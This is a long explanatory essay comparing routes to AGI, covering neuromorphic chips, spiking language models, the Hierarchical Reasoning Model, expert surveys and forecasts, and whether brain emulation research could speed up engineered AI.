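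The researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a method can win because it suits the chips people already have. Neural networks happened to suit processors developed for video games. Spiking networks might have done better if engineers had spent the same money on chips for them. A rival chip now has to compete with years of software development and hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

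### Would efficiency be enough?

More energy-efficient chips would probably not bring AGI much sooner by themselves, because electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or 7 cents' worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, eliminating its electricity use would cut costs by only 3.5%. Including the electricity used for cooling would raise that figure somewhat.

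Efficiency matters more when companies cannot get enough power for a new data centre. If a chip did the same work with a tenth of the electricity, they could run ten times as many chips on the same power supply. But the chips would have to be good at training large models, and neuromorphic hardware is weakest at that. If they were, companies would presumably use them to train more AI models of the conventional kind.

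Running an AGI doesn't require a brain's efficiency either. Commenting on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader argued that robots with human-level intelligence and brain-sized computers would eventually need something like neuromorphic chips. Byrnes replied that a computer could probably use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. That is 200 kilowatts, or about $20 an hour at the electricity price above. The reader's point about robots is still plausible, but it concerns how widely people could use AGI once it exists.

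Neuromorphic chips could matter more if they helped machines learn continuously. Intel suggests that language models on such chips might one day keep learning and avoid expensive retraining, though it describes this as research. Zhejiang University's chips can already change their connections while running. But updating a model cheaply doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting. Engineers would still need a rule for changing the connections without erasing what the model already knows.

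Olin-Ammentorp also thinks that neuromorphic engineers should focus less on efficient arithmetic, which chip companies are already improving quickly, and more on dense, cheap memory and learning in place. He estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest AI chip in his survey. He finds that a person's body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. If the brain does have a better way to learn, that algorithm may matter more than the hardware.

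### What deep learning took from neuroscience

Conventional AI already contains some old ideas from neuroscience, and Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace several of them in *Bridging Brains and Machines*. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple units that switch on when their inputs reach a threshold, and Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the connections between cells that are active together. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found that the visual system processes images in stages. Their finding inspired convolutional networks, which detect simple features such as edges and combine them into more complex ones.

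Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating weight changes, is based more on calculus than on biology. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. Supporters of brain-like AGI think AI still lacks some of the brain's most useful methods.

### Byrnes's case for rebuilding the learning algorithm

Byrnes argues that engineers could build a brain-like AGI long before anyone fully understands the brain. He starts with how strangely evolved systems work. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit with 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to depend on electrical side effects that a human designer would have avoided. Crabs and lobsters have a group of about 30 neurons that controls part of the stomach. Biologists have mapped its wiring and studied it for decades,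 but still can't fully explain how it works.

Those neurons simply produce a rhythm, though, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes thinks this is true more generally. If a brain circuit does something useful, people should be able to find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary software to do it without reproducing the neurons.

Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which is important for perception, language and planning. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. An adult's neocortex is very complicated, but much of that complexity could come from decades of learning, and the algorithm that did the learning might be short. If so, engineers could run it on ordinary chips and let it learn for itself, without scanning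 anyone's brain.

The size of the human genome gives this argument some support. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. If Olin-Ammentorp is right, the synapses hold at least 79,000 times as much. Genes therefore cannot specify every connection, and most of the wiring must come from general growth rules, chance and learning. This doesn't prove that the learning algorithm is simple, since 750 megabytes is enough for a very complicated program.

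Byrnes even expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. Engineers who want a machine that can talk and invent things know what they are aiming for. To understand everything about the worm, biologists would have to work out which of its many quirks help it survive, including some that might matter only once in several generations. In 2020, Byrnes expected brain-inspired AGI to arrive before uploading. He guessed that it might take a few decades, but admitted that this timing rested on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

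### Objections to Byrnes

Some researchers doubt that the brain has one main learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that it does, and traces the idea to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. It also describes the opposing view, that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs. On that view, any general learning happens only in certain parts of the brain, and engineers might have to rebuild many specialised circuits.

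The research company Galois suggests that AI researchers may pay too much attention to the cortex because its regular layers look like an artificial neural network. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks the cortex needs signals from deeper parts of the brain, for example to mark human speech as worth listening to. He is much less confident that the circuits behind human instincts have a simple explanation. He doesn't think AGI needs all those instincts, but he thinks understanding them would help make it safe.

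The brain might also learn well without a special algorithm. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that people and language models differ mainly in scale and training. A brain has far more connections than a language model and learns from far less data. The essay suggests training very large networks on small, varied and carefully chosen datasets, changing the weights in unusually large steps. If this worked, engineers could get more human-like learning from the kinds of networks they already use.

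Even if Byrnes is right that the algorithm is simple, it may be hard to find. Natural selection takes only a few sentences to explain, but nobody worked it out until the nineteenth century. The stomach neurons are also a convenient example because their function is obvious. Nobody can yet describe the function of a small piece of cortex as precisely, so it is harder to know what code would replace it.

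His argument is more convincing against emulation than against conventional AI. If engineers can replace the brain's complicated circuits with simple code, they have little reason to copy those circuits neuron by neuron. But they may also reach the same abilities with an algorithm the brain doesn't use.

### Spiking language models

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the most ambitious attempts to combine spikes with a large language model. In 2025, Pan and colleagues released two versions, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They built both by changing the architecture of Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it further on about 150 billion tokens (pieces of words), roughly 2% of the amount usually used to train a model from scratch. Much of the information in SpikingBrain therefore comes from ordinary training.

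They avoided the problems of training spiking neurons by simplifying the neurons. Each unit produces a whole number, which a graphics processor can handle like any other. The number becomes spikes only when the finished model runs on a suitable chip. A 5 could become five spikes in a row, or the binary pattern 101, which needs two spikes in three time slots. About 69% of the slots contain no spike, so an event-driven chip could skip them.

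The most striking result has little to do with spikes. With a prompt of 4 million tokens, the smaller model starts its answer more than 100 times faster than the conventional version. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Half of the smaller model's layers use "linear attention", which keeps a running summary of fixed size:

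S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀv_t

Here S_t is the summary after token t, and k_t and v_t are lists of numbers the model calculates from that token. The summary stays the same size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The other layers look only at the most recent text. Pan and colleagues compare the summary to human memory, which also compresses the past. The resemblance is loose, and linear attention is useful regardless because it saves computing time on ordinary processors.

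*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison. It describes a newer model made from Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The newer model averaged 66.3 on eight tests, compared with 69.6 for Qwen3-4B's base version, and scored lower on seven of them. The largest gap was on a test of using information from long texts, where it scored 50.9 and Qwen3-4B scored 62.3. The conversion used little data, so more training might close some of the gap. The spikes themselves reduced performance by only 0.69%.

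The expected energy savings are useful but modest. In a computer simulation of a neuromorphic chip, spikes cut power consumption by 46% to 48% compared with a conventional design that used 8-bit numbers. About 64% of SpikingBrain's time slots were silent. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that neurons in the brain fire 0.7 times a second on average, which would leave more than 99.9% of one-millisecond slots silent. SpikingBrain's much higher activity limits how much energy an event-driven chip can save.

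### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The brain seems to combine slow and fast processes, so HRM has one module that plans slowly and another that works quickly on details. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that HRM, with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, could solve difficult Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC puzzles that were hard for much larger language models.

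The ARC puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, an older and simpler test than the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient reported a score of 41%.

ARC Prize checked the model on puzzles that were not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32%, which was impressive for such a small model but not the best at the time. HRM scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered:

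| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score stays within about 5 percentage points |
| Let the model revise its answer once, instead of not at all | Score rises by 13 points |
| Train only on examples from the puzzles in the final test | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle for training, instead of 1,000 | Score stays within about 4 points of the best |

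HRM's brain-inspired modules made little difference. HRM also used more computing power than the ordinary transformer, which may explain some of its small advantage. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly feeding the model's answer back into it to be improved. Training the model this way raised its score by more than 15 points, even when it got only one attempt at the final answer.

HRM's repeated revision could fairly be called brain-like too, because the brain has many loops that send signals back to earlier stages. But engineers did not need the brain to think of it. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design, had a similar loop.

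The result also provides little evidence about general reasoning. HRM gives each puzzle an identification number and learns what to do with that number from the puzzle's examples. It cannot attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data. Training on a test puzzle's examples is legitimate because the model doesn't see the answer, but a person can solve a new puzzle without retraining.

Later work made the hierarchy look even less important. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with a single small network that repeatedly improves its answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites evidence that HRM's gains came mostly from repetition. However, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that the original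 results left it unclear how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's performance came from the network's design, extra computing during the test, or assumptions that suit these particular puzzles.

### Has any system won by being more like a brain?

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, departs further from conventional AI than SpikingBrain or HRM does. Hawkins's theory is that the cortex consists of many small units that each learn their own models of objects and vote on what they are sensing. The project's software, Monty, learns the shape of an object by moving a sensor across it, much as a person might explore a cup with a fingertip. Its developers have tested it on recognising household objects and working out their orientation. This could be useful for robots but is a long way from language or scientific reasoning.

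None of these systems has beaten the best conventional models on a general task because of its brain-like features. To show that such a feature was responsible for a win, researchers would need to remove it, keep the rest of the system and the computing power the same, and find that the system did much worse on a broad range of problems. The closest thing to such a test involved HRM, and an ordinary transformer did almost as well.

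Convolutional networks are a better example of success, though on a narrower task. In 2012, one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. An important reason was its structure, which Hubel and Wiesel's work had helped inspire. But in 2020, Google researchers showed that transformers with much less of that structure built in could do as well if they trained on enough images. Brain-like designs may therefore help most where data is scarce, as it is in robotics, because a more general network may be able to learn the same structure when it has plenty of data.

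## What do surveys and forecasts say about which comes first?

Recent forecasts mostly place AGI between the late 2020s and 2050, while the more careful estimates for human brain emulation run from the late 2040s to the end of the century. Those dates suggest that engineered AI will come first. But most AGI forecasts don't predict which route will produce it, and the surveys that compared the routes are small and more than ten years old.

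### Polls that compared the routes

In the most direct survey of this question, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked participants at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose an emulation, 12 chose a machine "substantially inspired by biology" and 12 chose a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird.

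So 20 of the 32 expected some kind of brain-based machine to arrive first. However, if such people were evenly divided between the three answers, a sample of 32 would split at least this unevenly by chance about 60% of the time. Only about 41% of the participants returned the form, and they had all chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves recommended taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

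Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. In one question, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

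| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| A method nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
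| Methods that imitate evolution | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

The other four options got between 2.6% and 23.7%. The groups differed significantly only on emulation, which 46% of the 72 respondents from two AGI conferences chose, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

The evidence for trusting the famous authors and dismissing the enthusiasts is thin. Of the 100 authors, 29 responded and none chose emulation. Even if those 29 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with about 10% support among such researchers. The totals also imply that roughly a quarter of the other two groups chose emulation. These were people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and members of a Greek AI association. However, Müller and Bostrom had organised one of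 the AGI conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap, so their audience may have been unusually interested in emulation.

The question also did not ask which approach would succeed first, so someone could choose emulation because attempts at it would teach engineers how the brain works. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and they attached little importance to the particular options. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates respondents gave.

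Hindsight gives another reason for caution. The respondents answered just before artificial neural networks pulled ahead of the other research programmes. Today's language models combine these networks with faster hardware and large datasets, and each of the three got less than 40%. Cognitive science got the most votes but has contributed much less to those models.

An older poll shows how much wording can matter. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 44 of 89 people thought that, within 50 years, scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. But only 23 of 123 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence in that time. Müller and Bostrom, who published these results, don't explain the difference. Some participants may have distinguished simulating thought from simulating all of intelligence, or they may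 have just reacted to the word "every".

The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, held a two-day workshop in 2011 that considered which of the two brain-based routes would come first. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, indicates that the group thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. One commenter objected that a model of a neuron doesn't give engineers a mind, just as a transistor doesn't give them AI. Another replied that evolution had already arranged neurons into an intelligent system, so engineers would have an example to follow and could start with the brain's simpler parts. The reply explains why partial knowledge might be useful, but it doesn't show that engineers could turn it into general intelligence. According to the workshop's report, there were also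 many shortcomings in how the group's opinions were collected.

### Where neuromorphic ends and engineered begins

Of these polls, only the one from January 2011 included a choice between a brain-inspired machine and an artificial one, and it did not define the boundary. Suppose two respondents both expected the first AGI to be a language model with a memory system based on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. One might call it substantially inspired by biology, while the other might call it completely artificial because nearly everything else about it came from ordinary engineering.

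A better survey would describe several possible machines and ask people to classify them, then ask how likely each kind is to come first. A simple vote doesn't distinguish twelve people who are certain that the first AGI will be brain-inspired from twelve who think this only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

The most-cited AI authors were well placed to judge AI research, but not necessarily how soon someone could scan a brain, so neuroscientists' opinions would be valuable too. None of the polls above asked AI researchers and neuroscientists separately for the probability that each route would arrive first.

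### When could emulation arrive?

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) offers one of the most explicit forecasts. Its Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

Each run of Sandberg's model sets the level of detail an emulation would need, usually close to level 5 on the roadmap's 11-level scale. That level determines how many neurons, synapses or molecules the computer must track, and therefore how much computing power it needs. The model also covers funding, scanning and progress in neuroscience. An emulation becomes possible once all the requirements are met.

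Needing computing, scanning and neuroscience all at once delays brain emulation. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In Sandberg's model, the main cause of delay varied from run to run. Emulation tended to arrive early when a fairly simple model of the brain was enough, while computing power was more often the problem in runs where emulation arrived late.

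In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson quotes Sandberg's results as a 10% chance of emulation before 2040, 25% by 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074, assuming that it arrives eventually. Mandelbaum gives a date of 2064, which also seems to come from Sandberg's 2014 work. That is five years later than the 50% date Hanson quotes, a small difference given that the middle half of the model's results covers 27 years.

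Hanson mainly objects to the model's assumption that the cost of computing will soon reach a floor, relative to the money available for an emulation project. The model's costs get close to this floor by about 2040. In some runs, an emulation needs more computing power than a project can afford at that price, so it never arrives, and those runs don't count towards the dates above. If costs kept falling, emulation would eventually arrive in some of these runs, which would make it more likely overall but would probably make its median date later.

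Schons bases his forecast on recent laboratory progress and conversations with experts. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

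Schons's optimistic date is close to the year by which Sandberg's model gave emulation a 25% chance. Judging by these two forecasts, which are not strictly comparable, 12 years of better microscopes and software do not seem to have brought the expected date much closer. Bostrom's estimate in his 2014 book was similar. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book, summarises his view as emulation technology becoming attainable "very roughly" by mid-century. The guide also mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules.

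The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much bolder prediction. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* reports that he expected that by 2029 people would understand the brain and have computers powerful enough to emulate it. With about three years left, nobody has emulated even a worm, so he will almost certainly be wrong.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a talk by Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome on uploading a human brain within five years. He proposed scanning every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about 1,000 times as much. McIntyre's proposal is more useful as a plan for a crash programme than as a forecast.

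### When could AGI arrive?

Forecasts for AGI have moved much more. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. They also describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

Two newer sources disagree by almost two decades about when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a much stricter definition of AGI.

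| Forecasters | What they had to date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system, which must also have robotic skills | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
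| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The last two rows apply only if most of the panel's members would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and the panel's median answer gave that an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is about 40%, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

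The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI's time horizon doubles. Starting from METR's figure of 16 hours in May 2026, it would take about seven doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That would happen in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, or in late 2028 if it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, the project's newer estimate. Nobody knows whether a system with a one-year horizon on software tasks would be an AGI.

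Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI forecasters have no record of resolved predictions to check their accuracy against. Framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition, and asking about a different milestone can move it much further. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after their date for machines that beat people at every task. The time companies need to adopt the machines might explain some of that gap, but the gap seems too long for adoption to explain all of it.

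Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasts on questions such as Metaculus's have gone from about 50 years away to about five. Emulation forecasts have not moved nearly as far. The gap between the routes has widened mainly because people now expect engineered AI sooner, and much less because they have lost confidence in emulation.

Schons's late 2040s and the expert panel's 2050 look close but are not directly comparable. The first is an optimistic date for emulation, the second is a cautious date for AGI, and they use different standards. An emulation of a typical adult would be an enormous success by Schons's standard but would fail the panel's, which requires better than 90th-percentile performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. If both routes only had to match one well-educated adult, the date for engineered AI would presumably be earlier than 2050.

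Many forecasting questions are also worded so that any type of machine can count as AGI. If an emulation counts, a forecast for AGI includes the chance that emulation comes first, so the AGI date can't be later than the emulation date. To compare the routes properly, forecasters would have to give a separate date for AGI that wasn't made by copying a brain.

### Calculating the odds

We also cannot work out the odds that emulation comes first from separate dates for each route, because both dates are very uncertain. Emulation could have a later median date and still come first if engineered AI takes longer than expected.

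Suppose we divide the future into periods and assume that progress on one route tells us nothing about the other. Let eᵢ be the probability that emulation arrives in period i, aᵢ the probability that engineered AGI arrives in that period, and Lᵢ the probability that engineered AGI arrives later or never. If both arrive in the same period, we can treat each as equally likely to be first. Then:

P(emulation first) = Σ eᵢ × (½aᵢ + Lᵢ)

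The probabilities in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works. For engineered AGI, they are lower than Metaculus's and higher than the expert panel's. For emulation, they are lower than Sandberg's because they include a chance that it never arrives. The example leaves out neuromorphic AGI. Including it could only reduce emulation's chance of being first.

| Period | Engineered AGI arrives | Emulation arrives | Emulation arrives first |
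|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040 | 60% | 2% | 2% × (30% + 40%) = 1.4% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 18% | 18% × (10% + 20%) = 5.4% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 30% | 30% × (5% + 10%) = 4.5% |
| Not by 2100 | 10% | 50% | Not counted |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 11.3% |

Emulation comes first in about 11% of cases, engineered AGI in about 84%, and neither arrives by 2100 in the remaining 5%.

Most of emulation's 11.3% chance of arriving first comes from futures in which engineered AGI has not arrived by 2060. Those futures have a 20% probability and contribute 8.5 of the 11.3 percentage points. Emulation comes first in 42.5% of them, and the share is below half because emulation might not arrive this century either. If engineered AGI arrives by 2060, emulation comes first only 3.5% of the time.

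The result depends on the inputs, but emulation is competitive only with optimistic ones. If we instead give emulation a 10% chance by 2040 and another 40% by 2060, close to Sandberg's figures, and add 40% for the rest of the century, it comes first 25% of the time. That is a substantial chance, but it assumes emulation is almost certain to succeed eventually.

Governments could also cause the stall by banning the development of more powerful AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that most of the value of funding emulation to make AI safer comes from a scenario in which a global moratorium lasts long enough for emulation to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk from AI. It considers both parts unlikely. In the example, a moratorium that reliably delayed engineered AGI until after 2060 would give emulation the same 42.5% chance, unless the moratorium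 also slowed brain research or governments spent much more on that research.

The assumption that the two routes are independent is probably wrong, because better AI can help scientists map and model brains. Suppose emulation is half as likely in each period if engineered AGI has not arrived by 2060, and one-eighth more likely if it has. Emulation's overall chance of arriving by 2100 is still 50%, but its chance of arriving first falls from 11.3% to 7.4%, because AI helps emulation mostly in the futures where engineered AGI has already arrived.

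AI could instead improve emulation's odds if it transformed brain research many years before it became general. If such help raised emulation's chances to 8% by 2040 and 27% between 2041 and 2060, with 15% for the rest of the century, emulation would come first about 16% of the time. AI would have to speed up the whole process, which Schons doubts it will do, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps and software can't make the chemistry of preparing brain tissue run much faster.

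## Does progress on one route speed up the others?

Progress on one route can help the others. AI software already does much of the mapping of brains, but AI developers have so far gained very little from recent neuroscience. That could change if emulation researchers worked out how the brain learns, because engineers could use that knowledge to build a neuromorphic AGI.

### Bostrom's technology coupling

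Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, and applies it to brain emulation and neuromorphic AI. Researchers trying to emulate a brain might never succeed but still learn enough about the cortex to build an AI that imitates some of its organisation.

An emulation can fail if a single part is missing, but the designer of a neuromorphic AI can work around missing parts. Bostrom therefore expects neuromorphic AI to come first, then perhaps a crude emulation with a distorted but roughly human mind, and later a faithful copy of a person.

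Emulation researchers would also collect valuable data that AI developers could use years before the emulation work was finished. Decades might pass between the first scans of insect-sized pieces of brain and the first complete human scan. In that time, developers might train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as they now train language models to reproduce text, in the hope that it would pick up some of the brain's ways of learning and generalising.

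This might not work. The brain's wiring evolved to suit biological neurons, so it may be of little use to artificial ones that behave differently. Training on recorded brain activity partly avoids this problem, because the network could use any wiring that gave the right results, but the necessary recordings don't exist yet. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a plan for faster emulation, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspected that a model about the size of GPT-4 could learn to predict brain activity, but saw the shortage of good recordings as the obstacle.

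### Does emulation research do more harm than good?

In a recent online debate, one critic went further than Bostrom and argued that emulation research is harmful by default. The critic thinks AGI would probably wipe out humanity if people built it before they knew how to control it. The critic accepts that a finished emulation could help prevent this, but objects to everything researchers would produce on the way to one.

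Some parts of an emulation are much harder to study than others, so researchers would spend years with only partial emulations. The critic counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation. If a partial emulation reproduced something that makes human brains powerful, AI companies would copy it. Solving all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would mostly bring uncontrolled AGI closer. Most research programmes that made any progress would probably end up in that range.

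Emulation researchers might try to finish sooner by using machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, training the missing parts until the whole model worked. The critic thinks this would make things worse, because it is easier to find a learning rule that works than to find the one people have. The resulting mind might seem human for 30 seconds and then steadily less so. Its builders would also have shown AI companies how to turn partial knowledge of the brain into a more capable machine. A secret project could in principle keep this method from those companies, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years.

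The argument depends on the claim that a partial emulation too weak to interest AI companies can't be much progress towards a whole one. Berkeley's fruit fly model is a counterexample, because it was a real advance in emulation, yet a company training language models has no obvious use for a circuit that extends a fly's mouthpart. The critic's case is much stronger for research on how mammals learn, since lasting learning is one of the main abilities that engineered AI still lacks.

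Byrnes mostly agrees with the critic. He would guess that an emulation project was harmful if he knew no details about it, but he thinks connectomics is an exception. He worries most about people discovering the cortex's learning algorithm, and he doubts that a whole-brain map would add much to what they can already learn about it. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a small laboratory can study one patch in detail on an ordinary grant, and thousands of such studies already exist.

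A whole-brain map would be more useful for studying innate drives such as compassion and loneliness. Byrnes thinks that these drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, and that researchers carefully describe only about ten more groups a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers decide which groups to study first. Byrnes thinks this work could make an AGI safer without helping anyone build one.

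The critic replied that people have often promised a large gain in safety in return for a small acceleration of AI, with bad results, and that funders have been poor at telling which projects would deliver. Some projects may be worth funding, the critic argued, but funders who can't identify them should put their money elsewhere. But the critic conceded that the argument isn't mainly about connectomics, and that a project limited to mapping the brain's wiring might not help AI developers.

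They also disagree about strategy. The critic wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, while Byrnes thinks somebody will build it eventually and that safety research is worth a very small risk of speeding it up. Byrnes is more convincing on the narrower question of what AI companies would gain from a wiring map, because the map would not show how the connections change.

### Which discoveries would AI developers want?

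Emulation research includes several kinds of work, and some would help AI developers much more than others. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Kind of work | What it contributes to an emulation | Likely help to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and tracing | The wiring of a particular brain | Small: some hints about how to connect the parts of a system |
| Neuron models | How a cell responds within milliseconds or seconds | Small: trained networks do well with much simpler units |
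| Large recordings of activity | Data for fitting and testing the model | Uncertain: developers might use them as training data |
| Learning rules | How connections change over hours, days and weeks | Possibly large: they might allow lasting learning without catastrophic forgetting |

Engineers could use better neuron models as components of a neuromorphic AI, but they would still need to know how to arrange billions of them. This weakens the case some people would make for ranking neuron models above scanning.

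An emulation project could therefore do most of the scanning and neuron modelling first and leave the learning rules until last. The researchers would still need to work out those rules, the knowledge that would help their competitors most, because an emulation that could not learn would not be an AGI.

Even that knowledge might be hard for engineers to use. Neuroscientists have known about spike-timing-dependent plasticity for decades, but it has not led to language models with lasting memory. Before engineers could use a rule about molecules in a synapse, they would probably need to know what it achieves for the brain as a whole.

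### A day for $100 million

In 2026, the LessWrong writer who estimated what an emulation would cost to run also calculated that spending $100 million on emulation research would make AGI arrive about one day sooner.

The calculation needs two numbers. One is the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to how the brain computes, which the writer puts at $1–2 billion. On the central estimate, $100 million is about 7% of that, so it buys 0.07 years' worth of research. The other is neuroscience's share of progress in AI, for which the central estimate is 3%:

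0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Lower and higher values for both numbers give a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

To estimate the 3% share, the writer listed 20 major advances in deep learning. Only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, clearly drew on neuroscience. Another five had a weak connection to it, and 13 had none, including all seven from 2015 or later. The writer thinks the most likely share is zero, but uses an average of 3% to allow for the possibility that neuroscience turns out to matter more.

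An average of one day could reflect a small chance of a much larger effect. The writer also considers a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of making a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years. Since $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's spending, it would buy roughly a 1-in-700 chance of that discovery. The average gain would be about two and a half days, but in nearly every case the money would have no effect.

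*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that AI needs more ideas from biology to succeed in real-world environments. If so, neuroscience could contribute more to AI as companies put more effort into robots, though they might solve the same problems by collecting more data.

A bigger weakness of the calculation is its assumption that emulation research is no more useful to AI developers than other relevant neuroscience. The critic in the online debate would reject this, because emulation researchers deliberately look for the mechanisms behind human intelligence. Even if their work were ten times as useful, though, spending $100 million on it would bring AGI forward by only about eight days. That is good evidence that a modest grant would do little harm. It is weaker evidence about the critic's main target, a programme that gets most of the way to emulating a human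 brain, because such a programme would cost far more.

### Eth's race argument

Tools that help both brain-based routes could still make neuromorphic AGI less likely to arrive first. Eth gives the example of nanoscale probes, which he thinks would help emulation most, neuromorphic AGI somewhat less, and engineered AI little directly. This matters to him because he considers neuromorphic AGI the least safe kind, since it would be messy like a brain but lack a person's values.

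The table uses invented dates to show what could happen if probes brought neuromorphic AGI forward by 5 years and emulation by 10:

| Engineered | Neuromorphic | Emulation | First without probes | First with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2060 | 2063 | Engineered | Engineered |
| 2080 | 2060 | 2063 | Neuromorphic | Emulation, in 2053 |
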